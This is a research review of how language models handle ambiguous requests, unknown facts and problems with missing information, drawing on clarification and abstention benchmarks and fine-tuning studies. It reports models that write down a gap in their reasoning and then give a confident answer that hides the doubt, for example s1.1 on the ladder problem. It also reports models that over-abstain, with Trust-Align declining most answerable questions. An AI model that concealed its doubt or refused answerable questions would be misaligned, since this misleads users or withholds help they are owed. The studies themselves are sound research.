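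Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23.2% accuracy. They were right on 96.1% of requests that needed no question and about 2% of those that did. Because 139 of the 578 test requests needed no question, a system that never asked one would score 24%.

RIFTS shows clearly that these models answered by default, but it is less convincing evidence that answering was a mistake. One request labelled as needing clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", and a doctor might sensibly list the common causes first and ask questions afterwards. The forecaster is also weak on ordinary requests, scoring 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose to 54.5% when the team used a forecaster to decide when to tell it to ask. But the same kind of forecaster had selected the test questions, so the gain in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

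### Some assistants ask far more than others

Assistants differ considerably in how readily they ask for missing information. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) graded 25 models' replies to simulated requests that each lacked a crucial piece of information. A reply lost four of its ten points if its questions missed the most important gap. Asking was one of six behaviors they used to measure how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions. Across the six, support was low to moderate, varied substantially between developers, and did not consistently increase with model capability.

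Models of about the same size can also differ widely in how often they ask. In *Generation Space Size* (2025), Qwen3-8B asked a clarifying question at least once in ten attempts on 382 of 871 prompts, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so on 124. Both had been trained to follow instructions, so any effect of that training on asking varies between models.

RegretBench, which Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, also tests whether a model stops asking in time. Each conversation opens with an ambiguous question, and a simulated user has one meaning in mind. The model can ask up to five times before it answers. It earns 1 point for finding the right meaning, with deductions for every token it writes and for questions that don't help.

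| Model | Clarifying turns per conversation | Found the right meaning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | 0.002 | 39.1% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 79.3% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.38 | 83.9% | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.14 | 79.5% | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 4.08 | 74.5% | −4.24 |

K2-V2 almost never asked clarifying questions and found the right meaning about half as often as GPT-4.1. Llama 4 Scout asked nearly twice as much as GPT-4.1 but was no better at finding the right meaning. K2-Think V2's very low score comes mostly from the penalty for tokens, because this reasoning model writes at great length, and less from asking too many questions.

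GPT-4.1 was also among the models that almost never asked in Su and Cardie's test. The two benchmarks use different questions, and Ta and colleagues kept only questions that a reader could recognize as ambiguous from the wording. They also gave the model a user who would reply. A model's rate of asking therefore depends heavily on the setting, and a low rate in a one-question quiz doesn't mean the model can't ask.

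### Adding clarifications to the demonstrations

If demonstrations lack clarifying questions, the obvious experiment is to train on demonstrations that include them. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) ran this experiment with PACIFIC, a set of conversations about company finances. In one conversation, the user asks for net sales from a product category, and the assistant has to ask which year because the table covers two.

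Su and Healey fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both already trained to follow instructions. In the training conversations, the assistant asked for the missing detail when a question was ambiguous and answered when it was clear.

| Model | Right choice on ambiguous turns | Right choice on clear turns | Right choice and correct final answer, ambiguous turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 0.3% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
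| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 68.1% | 98.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 5.3% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after SFT | 71.3% | 99.1% | 12.8% |

Both models went from almost never asking to asking on about 70% of the ambiguous turns. Llama lost about one point on clear turns, and Qwen gained nearly two. (The paper's text describes a small loss for Qwen, but its table shows the gain.) So imitation can teach models to ask when the examples include asking, without making them ask about everything.

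Su and Healey also extended the training conversations with synthetic turns and varied the share involving clarification from 10% to 90%. Llama chose correctly on 75–80% of ambiguous turns and Qwen on 70–79%, with no steady trend. This is consistent with the gradient argument, which applies only to situations the model treats as alike. In the synthetic turns, the assistant asked only when the question was ambiguous, so raising the share of clarifications also raised the share of ambiguous questions, without changing how the assistant responded to them.

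The experiment doesn't show why the two models rarely asked questions to begin with, because both had already been through instruction training and Su and Healey didn't test earlier versions. They also didn't train a control on the same conversations without the clarifications, though learning the financial subject matter alone is unlikely to have produced so many questions.

Reaching the right answer remained much harder than deciding to ask. When Llama correctly chose to ask, its final answer was right only 28% of the time, and Qwen's was right 18% of the time. Some of these failures came from asking the wrong question, since the simulated user supplied the missing detail only if the model asked about it and otherwise replied "irrelevant". A model could also get the detail and then miscalculate, as both models often did on clear questions. Adding a one-sentence reason for each choice to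 the training data halved Llama's rate of correct final answers on ambiguous turns.

### When people would rather have an answer

An assistant that asks too many questions is annoying. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that experienced users may know that a request is vague and prefer a good guess to a delay.

People also often guess instead of asking. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined 100 dialogues in which one person told another how to build a structure in the game Minecraft. Clarifying questions made up 3.1% of utterances and were usually about a missing color, position or orientation. When a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to two things, the builders almost never asked which was meant. They placed the blocks and then checked with "like that?". A misplaced Minecraft block takes a second to move, and a wrong paragraph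 from a chat assistant is nearly as quick to correct, but a coding agent may work for hours on a misread request.

Models told to ask questions tend to ask too many. When Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 such an instruction in the 2024 *Grounding Gaps* experiment, its follow-ups rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of turns, compared with 27.9% for humans, but its agreement with people on when to clarify stayed at or below chance. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) likewise report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

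Well-chosen questions, however, seem to please people. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or finding an apartment. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, which the researchers had chosen from a larger pool for relevance. These users felt better understood and were more satisfied. Their answers also shaped the recommendation, so part of the satisfaction may come from a better match.

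Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement. People who had answered the assistant's questions spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, mistakes included, which a satisfaction rating wouldn't reveal. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about. For example, an assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a smart lock themselves, respect that choice, and still recommend an arrangement that misses their one-week deadline.

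## Models trained to answer what they do not know

A clarifying question helps when the user has left something out. If the question is clear but the model doesn't know the answer, it should say so. The wording of the question doesn't show whether a given model knows the answer, so the same question can call for doubt from one model and a plain answer from another.

People who write demonstrations answer from what they know, and a model trained to imitate them learns to give their answers whether or not it has the same knowledge. *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) describes this mismatch in both directions. A demonstrator who knows more than the model rarely needs to ask for information, so the model learns to ask just as rarely, fills gaps in its knowledge with guesses and acts as if it had known the answers. A demonstrator who knows less than the model trains it to gather information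 it doesn't need.

### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in April 2023 in a lecture at UC Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarized the lecture, and Goldberg (2023) restated the argument in an essay. It goes roughly like this:

1. A pretrained model already holds many facts, which Schulman pictures as a graph inside the network.
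2. Fine-tuning on questions and answers mainly teaches the model a way of using those facts, which carries over to new questions.
3. If the model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, a demonstration with that answer teaches it to state what it knows.
4. If it has never learned the title of the film about Han Solo, a demonstration with the correct title teaches it to produce an answer without knowing.
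5. The people writing demonstrations don't know which facts the model holds, so they can't avoid the second kind. If they write "I don't know" where the model does know, they teach it to withhold answers.
6. The model has some internal signal of whether it knows an answer, so it could learn to voice doubt at the right times.

Schulman concluded that demonstrations can teach a model how to express doubt, but that it needs reinforcement learning to learn when.

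The harm depends on the second premise. Goldberg points out that a model might simply memorize the title of the Han Solo film, which would do no damage. The sixth premise matters for the remedy because, without an internal signal, a model would have nothing to base its doubt on, however it was trained. According to The Decoder, Schulman thought models had such a signal, at least for simple questions.

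The fifth premise is the weakest, because a developer can ask the model each training question before fine-tuning and see whether it answers correctly. Goldberg argues that supervised training can't avoid the problem and that reinforcement learning is therefore necessary, but this holds only if developers don't do that check.

### Varying the share of unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this question on PaLM 2-S, a Google model now long out of date, using short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

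They put each question to the base model with ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt: the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled at random. They called a fact "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong, and "highly known" if the most likely answer was right with every prompt. A fact was "maybe known" if the most likely answer was right with only some prompts, and "weakly known" if only sampled answers were ever right.

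Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. A larger share lowered accuracy on new questions, but how much depended on the length of training, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When they stopped training at peak accuracy, after 5–10 passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes, when the model had learned every example, the unknown facts led to much lower accuracy. The table shows the results when all the training examples came from one category.

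| Facts used for fine-tuning | Highly known test facts, early stop | Highly known test facts, 50 passes | All test facts, early stop | All test facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% | 97.5% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

After long training on facts it did not know, the model got wrong 44% of the test questions it had consistently answered correctly before this training.

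A simple formula fits the results across datasets and training lengths fairly well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

$k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy for that dataset fell from 43.0% at the early-stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

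Accuracy also fell on seven types of question that never appeared in training. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without relying on what it knows. However, Schulman's argument is about questions the model could never answer, and they measured wrong answers to questions it could once answer. They also didn't measure how often the base model voiced doubt, so the experiment can't show that training suppressed this behavior.

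### Forgetting as a rival explanation

Newer models show the same damage, but the cause may be different. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts first rose to 93%, then dropped to 78.0% as it learned the unknown ones. When they trained it on known facts alone, it finished at 95.8%.

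To compare explanations, they then taught the model invented facts, some about subjects with plausible names, such as a city called Bergadena, and others about subjects with random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb42. The plausible names caused damage that grew with the number of facts, but with random identifiers the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A learned habit of answering without knowing should have caused damage in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause. On this account, storing a fact about Bergadena disturbs what the model knows about real cities because the model represents them similarly.

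This result is strong evidence that forgetting can explain much of what Gekhman and colleagues saw. It is weaker evidence against the habit explanation, because a habit learned on strings that look like serial numbers might not spread to real cities either. Other results also suggest interference. When the team updated only the attention layers, the model was trained on the same demonstrations but learned just 1.0% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on other known facts stayed at 93.1%. Training it to answer questions whose answers it did not know therefore did little harm to its existing knowledge unless it learned those answers.

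Kaplan and colleagues also prevented most of the damage by penalizing the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier version of itself, a method called self-distillation. The drop shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. This protects what the model has already learned, but they didn't test whether it makes the model more likely to say when it doesn't know an answer.

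### What a model answers when it has to guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the behavior at the center of Schulman's argument. They reasoned that a model has trouble learning the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions, but can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to be. The best single guess for the whole group is

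$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer for example $i$ and $L$ is the loss. With cross-entropy, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is simply how often each answer occurs in that set. This matches the earlier gradient argument, with unfamiliar questions as the cases the model treats as alike.

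Researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions whose answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. They fine-tuned a second copy on a dataset in which familiar questions had the same even spread, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second model's approached half B and half C.

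A second experiment used trivia questions and three sets of training answers. The first set gave the correct answer to every question. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The third had just as many "I don't know" answers, but for questions chosen without regard to familiarity.

As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second answered "I don't know" more often. The third also answered "I don't know", but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The second and third models were trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, so the difference came from which questions had those answers. Kovalenko and Redchych later found a similar result with tools, where examples of declining helped only when they contained the right cue.

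The result also supports Schulman's sixth premise. The second model could only have learned when to say "I don't know" by using some signal related to its own knowledge, though that signal may partly be how obscure a question looks. And it learned this through SFT, so imitation can teach a model when to voice doubt if someone first finds out what the model knows. (Reinforcement learning produced either guessing or "I don't know", depending on how the reward scored abstaining.)

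### Relabeling the unknown questions

A developer who finds facts in the training data that the model does not know can remove them. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta took a related step with Llama 3, aligning its fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining. But removing questions about unknown facts also removes the examples that could teach a model to voice doubt.

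Gekhman and colleagues kept the questions but changed the answers to "I don't know". With half the training set relabeled, the model answered 58.7% of test questions at the early stopping point and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 "I don't know" responses. The model trained on the original answers got 43 right and 57 wrong, so relabeling reduced wrong answers by about 35 and right answers by about 7. After relabeling, further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

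Zhang, Diao and colleagues had earlier used a softer version in *R-Tuning* (2023). They put each training question to the base model once and compared its answer with the correct one. They kept the correct answer in every demonstration but added "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. The fine-tuned model still gives an answer, along with an indication of how far to trust it.

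R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions in 10 of 12 comparisons across three older models and two datasets. The score was average precision, which is high when a model's correct answers come with more confidence than its wrong ones. Most of the gains were small, but three of the four comparisons for the largest model, LLaMA-13B, showed gains of between 10 and 17 points. The models trained with R-Tuning also scored higher on a dataset they had not seen in training, which suggests that what they learned wasn't tied to particular topics.

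A variant chose which examples to mark as unsure without using the correct answers. The team asked the base model each question ten times and calculated the entropy of its answers, $u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of answer $j$. Ten identical answers give 0, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. Marking the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure generally worked better than checking against the correct answers, so the variation in a model's answers is useful evidence of what it knows.

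### The cost in questions left unanswered

A model that learns to abstain (to give no definite answer, for example by saying it doesn't know) may also abstain when it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measures both appropriate and unnecessary abstention with questions about the video game Minecraft. Before answering, a model receives five passages from a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, and it may also use its own knowledge. That copy contains the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about features added to the wiki later, so the model should say that it lacks the information.

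One of these questions is how much protection copper horse armor gives, and the correct answer is 4 points. Llama 3.3 70B, tested without the passages, gave a made-up value of 8, while Qwen3 32B wrote that the item did not exist and gave 0. Neither response counts as a correct abstention. Across 27 models, larger ones answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to correct abstention.

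Thakur and colleagues also tested Trust-Align, two Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain when the supplied documents don't contain the answer.

| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Answer accuracy, all answerable | Answer accuracy, attempted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
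| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

(The two approximate figures follow from dividing one accuracy by the other.)

Fine-tuning made both models far better at declining questions they could not answer, but they also declined more than half of the questions they should have answered. Accuracy on the questions they still answered barely changed for the smaller model and fell slightly for the larger one. It would have risen if the models had become much better at recognizing gaps in their knowledge, because they would mostly have declined questions they were going to get wrong. On the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, the original model had scored 43.2%, not far below its overall score of 49.1%.

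Thakur and colleagues describe this as trading attempted answers for correct abstentions, not as improving the trade-off itself. A model that declined everything would score 100% on correct abstention, so they ask how high other models score while attempting at least as many answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its thinking mode off, reached 87.7% correct abstention while attempting 78.7% of answerable questions. Trust-Align scored about 2 points higher, a lead within the margin of error, but attempted little more than half as many.

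This trade-off line connects the best results of different models, so it doesn't show what any one model could achieve just by becoming more cautious. The original Qwen2.5 models were also well below the line. Gemma 4 31B, for example, attempted 95.7% of answerable questions, about the same as Qwen2.5 7B, but abstained correctly 83.3% of the time.

A third model, Abstain-R1 3B, gives a better comparison. It started from the same Qwen2.5 3B and learned by reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and name what was missing. Given Abstain-R1's prompt, the original model abstained correctly 75.7% of the time and attempted 75.9% of answerable questions. Abstain-R1 scored 87.7% and 73.1%. Gaining 12 points on the first measure while losing less than 3 on the second suggests that it did get better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, even though it also ended up no higher than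 the line.

Trust-Align's losses are weak evidence of how much adding "I don't know" to demonstrations harms a model, because its developers used preference optimization. They also trained it to answer only from the documents, while DeclineCraft lets models use their own knowledge. The documents-only rule can explain only some of the declined questions, since the search had found the right passage for 91.0% of the answerable ones.

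## Reasoning models and questions with missing information

Suppose a question states that the price of a payphone call drops to 20 cents a minute after 16 minutes, and asks how much a 36-minute call costs. The last 20 minutes cost 4 dollars, but the question doesn't give the rate for the first 16. If that rate were 25 cents a minute, the total would be 8 dollars, and at 50 cents it would be 12. Whether a model can answer a trivia question depends on what it knows, but nobody can answer this question, and a careful reader can see why from the wording alone.

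Reasoning models write out long working before they give a final answer. When a question leaves out necessary information, they often write that something is missing and then give a figure anyway. One might expect the working to prevent this, because anyone who tries to price the first 16 minutes will notice that the rate is missing.

### Six kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones a model shouldn't answer definitively. They sorted the unanswerable questions into six kinds:

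- **Answer unknown:** which country will host the 2050 Olympics.
- **False premise:** when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.
- **Stale:** the current audience score of a TV series, which may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective:** who the most innovative living inventor is.
- **Underspecified intent:** when "we" last missed a basketball tournament, with no team named.
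- **Underspecified context:** a problem that lacks a necessary detail, such as the payphone's opening rate.

To get more questions of the last kind, the team took math and science problems from well-known tests and deleted everything before the final question.

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Abstention can include a caveat, a clarifying question or a partial answer, as well as "I don't know". A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Its instructions included the correct label for each question, which may have made its judgments too lenient, though equally so for every model.

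The team also checked for over-declining by measuring how often abstentions were appropriate. On most datasets, nearly all of them were. Qwen2.5 32B had the best average recall, at 71%. Size made almost no difference among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, where the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 66% and the 405-billion-parameter version 68%.

### Abstention after each stage of training

Most developers release only the finished model, which makes it hard to tell which stage of training changed its behavior. The Allen Institute for AI also released the intermediate versions of its open model family. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 and applied SFT, then DPO on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning on verifiable answers (RLVR), which rewards a response only when a program can confirm that it is correct.

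Kirichenko and colleagues ran their benchmark on each version. Accuracy in the table refers to the answerable questions.

| Version | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretrained only | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After SFT | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

SFT raised the 8B model's abstention recall for most kinds of question but sharply lowered it for underspecified contexts, so average recall seems unchanged. Underspecified contexts make up 12 of the benchmark's 30 test sets (some of the 20 datasets supply several). The 70B model showed a similar pattern. The team tentatively suggests that the training data had too few prompts with underspecified contexts.

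The list of training data supports this explanation. Of the 939,344 prompts in the SFT mix, 10,983 (1.2%) came from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. Lambert and colleagues list its categories as incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate, humanizing and unsafe requests. For example, asking a text-only model to translate an audio file is an unsupported request, and asking a model about its personal experiences is a humanizing one. These categories overlap heavily with the kinds of question on which recall tended to rise.

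CoCoNot's incomplete requests don't cover the payphone problem, because its underspecified questions come from a dataset in which the question fails to say, for example, which country it refers to. AbstentionBench classifies these as underspecified intent. A missing number in a math problem is a different cue, and the rest of the training mix gave the model a lot of practice at ignoring that cue, since about 334,000 prompts, or 36% of the total, were math problems paired with solutions. A problem with one number removed looks much like these, just as an impossible instruction looked like an ordinary task to the robots trained to hold still.

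So abstention seems to have risen where the data showed it and fallen where they mostly showed answers. But the comparison has several weaknesses as evidence for this:

- AbstentionBench takes some of its questions from CoCoNot, whose training portion was in the Tülu mix. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the scores. It could explain some of the increases, but not the decrease.
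- A pretrained model often continues the text instead of answering the question, as its 42% accuracy suggests. Some of its "abstentions" may be rambling that the judge counted as doubt, so the true drop after SFT could be smaller.
- The mix also included 89,982 prompts from FLAN v2, a large compilation of older language tasks, which may contain some questions with missing context.
- Nobody trained a second version with underspecified problems added, which the benchmark's developers suggest as future work.

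Lambert and colleagues ran that last kind of test for safety. When they left the safety datasets out of SFT, the 8B model's average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. The same experiment with incomplete math problems would show whether including a small share of them prevents the loss.

DPO then raised recall by 10 points in both models. This gain may again reflect familiar material, because the preference data reused the CoCoNot prompts and drew on FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises that AbstentionBench also includes. RLVR then lowered recall by one or two points. A plausible reason is that RLVR gives the same zero reward for admitting that a problem can't be solved as for a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. But an average difference this small is weak evidence for that explanation.

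Meta used a different recipe on the same pretrained 8B model, with several rounds of SFT and DPO, and its instruction-tuned version did better, averaging 66%. A model trained with SFT therefore needn't abstain as rarely as Tülu does, though Meta's training data aren't public.

### What reasoning traces do to abstention

A larger drop appeared when developers turned ordinary assistants into reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the assistants they were built from, so both models in each pair had the same architecture and earlier training.

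| Starting model | Reasoning model | Recall before | Recall after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | s1.1 32B | 71% | 43% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 66% | 46% | 78% | 81% |

Recall fell by 28 and 20 percentage points, which average to the 24% drop the paper reports. It also fell on math and science questions, where reasoning models are usually strongest.

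This result bears directly on imitation because the developers made both models, s1.1 and R1 Distill, by SFT on traces in which a stronger model works through a problem and gives a final answer. The team suggests that rewards for correct answers bias reasoning models toward definite responses. But neither model had reinforcement learning after its starting model, so such rewards could have affected this step only through the stronger model, whose way of handling incomplete problems they learned by copying its traces.

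The comparison would be stronger if Kirichenko and colleagues had reported how many traces ended with the model declining to answer and how many involved incomplete problems. If every trace ended in an answer, the drop would be a clear example of training on completed tasks reducing abstention. They also had no control model trained on similar traces with some abstentions added. The drop could partly reflect a general shift toward long reasoning and a fixed answer format, like the one that may have affected the nutrition models in the opening section.

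The test procedure may also have contributed. The team gave the reasoning models up to 4,000 tokens for their working, then ended it and added text announcing a final answer. Seeing "Final Answer:" after unfinished working is a strong cue to supply one, and the starting models weren't given that cue. When the team let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed the same or got worse, so cutting the model off too soon doesn't fully explain the drop.

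Other reasoning models abstain more often. OpenAI's o1 averaged 66%, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning. Reasoning before answering therefore does not have to cause the large drop seen in the two imitation-trained models.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

One of the benchmark's problems asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 meters above the ground. The text giving the ladder's length and the speed of its base is missing. In its working, s1.1 wrote that the length wasn't given and that the user might have forgotten to include it. It then tried 5 meters because textbook ladders are often that long, tried other lengths, and worked backwards from the multiple-choice options. It gave a final answer of 6√2 meters per second and didn't mention its earlier doubt.

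When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the working as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, including on questions the models could answer. Doubt in the working therefore isn't always a sign that a model has found a real gap. s1.1 in particular learned to interrupt itself with "Wait" and check its steps.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure. It counts how often a model's working explicitly recognizes that information is missing and, separately, how often the final answer abstains. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B recognized that information was missing in 45.3% of incomplete questions and abstained in 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. Both models therefore abstained only about 40% of the time when they had recognized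 the problem.

Answering despite having written about the gap accounts for only about a third of the DeepSeek model's failures and about 40% of the Qwen model's. These estimates assume that the models recognized the gap whenever they abstained, as was true of all 200 abstentions in a manual check. On that assumption, the DeepSeek model noticed the gap but answered anyway on about 27% of the questions, and never mentioned it on about 55%. An instruction to check first for missing information raised abstention to 52.7% and 65.8%, which suggests that the models could also have avoided some of the remaining failures.

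Reasoning models don't always abstain from unanswerable questions, even with explicit permission. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told five reasoning models to reply "I don't know" if a math problem lacked information or couldn't be solved. The models abstained on between 16.9% and 54.2% of the unanswerable problems. When they failed to abstain, they sometimes invented an answer and sometimes kept reasoning without making progress until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

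The team then interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had gone in circles, the model abstained at least once, though repeated interruptions gave it many chances to do so. It could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, but when asking for the explanation, the team told it that the problem was unanswerable, which makes the flaw much easier to find.

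Liu and colleagues found better evidence in the models' internal activity. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using only that activity. By the end of the models' reasoning, most probes were right more than 80% of the time. The activity therefore contained the information, but a probe can detect a distinction that the model doesn't use. Showing that a model can act on what it has detected requires changing its behavior without teaching it to detect anything new.

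### Ten updates on the payphone problem

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, attempted this with the payphone problem. Their method needs two copies of the same model. One is the student, which they train. The other is the teacher, which stays fixed and receives an extra instruction to answer the question if the given information is sufficient and to abstain if it isn't. Training works as follows:

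1. The student sees only the payphone problem and writes 32 attempts at it.
2. The teacher reads each attempt token by token. At every point, it assigns probabilities to the next token, given the instruction and everything the student has written so far.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. The student writes 32 new attempts, and the process repeats until it has had ten updates.

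The student is not told that the problem is unanswerable. It trains on text it wrote itself, including its bad guesses, rather than on demonstrations. This resembles DAgger, except that the expert is the same model with two more sentences in its prompt.

At position $t$ of an attempt, let $s_t(v)$ be the probability that the student gives to $v$ as the next token, and $q_t(v)$ the probability that the teacher gives it. For an attempt of $T$ tokens, the loss is

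$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} s_t(v)\,\log\frac{s_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

The loss is large where the student assigns high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher. If there are only two ways to continue, and the student gives 90% to assuming a rate while the teacher gives it 30%, that position adds about 0.79 to the loss. If both give it 30%, the position adds nothing. Dividing by $T$ keeps long, circular attempts from dominating the update.

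Li and Gu tested three Qwen3 models on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions in math, history and science. In the table, "instruction only" means the untrained model given the teacher's instruction, and "trained" means the student without that instruction. False abstention is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained.

| Model | Version | Unanswerable, abstained | Answerable, correct | False abstention |
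|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 53.5% | 84.7% | 0.3% |
| | Instruction only | 69.6% | 82.6% | 0.6% |
| | Trained | 64.1% | 83.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| | Instruction only | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| | Trained | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 47.8% | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| | Instruction only | 78.7% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| | Trained | 85.9% | 89.1% | 2.6% |

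Ten training updates on one arithmetic problem nearly doubled Qwen3-4B's abstention rate. The improvement carried over to history and to graduate-level science, where the rate nearly tripled to 72.5%. The model's score on answerable questions fell by 3.5 points. The smallest model gained less and ended up below the level it reached with the instruction alone.

The two larger students abstained more than their own teachers, and copying the teacher on one problem doesn't obviously explain this. The updates may have lowered a general tendency to commit to an answer, so that on other questions it fell below the teacher's. The increase in false abstention fits this explanation. This would be the shared-bias effect from the worked example in the opening section, this time increasing abstention.

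### Which problems work as training examples

To find out what the student was learning from, Li and Gu repeated the ten updates on Qwen3-4B with other single problems. The original model abstained on 47.0% of the unanswerable questions.

| Training problem | Unanswerable, abstained | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Payphone, opening rate missing | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| Payphone, opening rate restored | 45.8% | 0.0% |
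| Answerable problem about picking apples | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| Answerable algebra problem | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Five short puzzles without math, details missing (average) | 76.7% | 5.4% |
| Similar puzzle with its rule stated | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| Request to answer "a general question", with no question given | 76.2% | 0.6% |

The payphone problem with its rate restored is the best control, since it differs from the original by one sentence. The teacher had the same instruction and the student had the same number of updates, but the student did not improve. So the improvement on the original depended on the missing rate, not on practice with telephone bills or on the training method alone. The puzzles without math show that the missing detail doesn't have to be a number. In one, the solver must work out which option someone chose under an unstated rule.

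The apple problem fits less well because it has no missing information, yet training on it raised abstention by almost 14 points. A teacher with permission to abstain may write a little differently even on a solvable problem, and copying those differences may be enough to shift the student. Li and Gu treat this control as a failure to transfer, but it suggests that a small part of the payphone result could also come from such differences.

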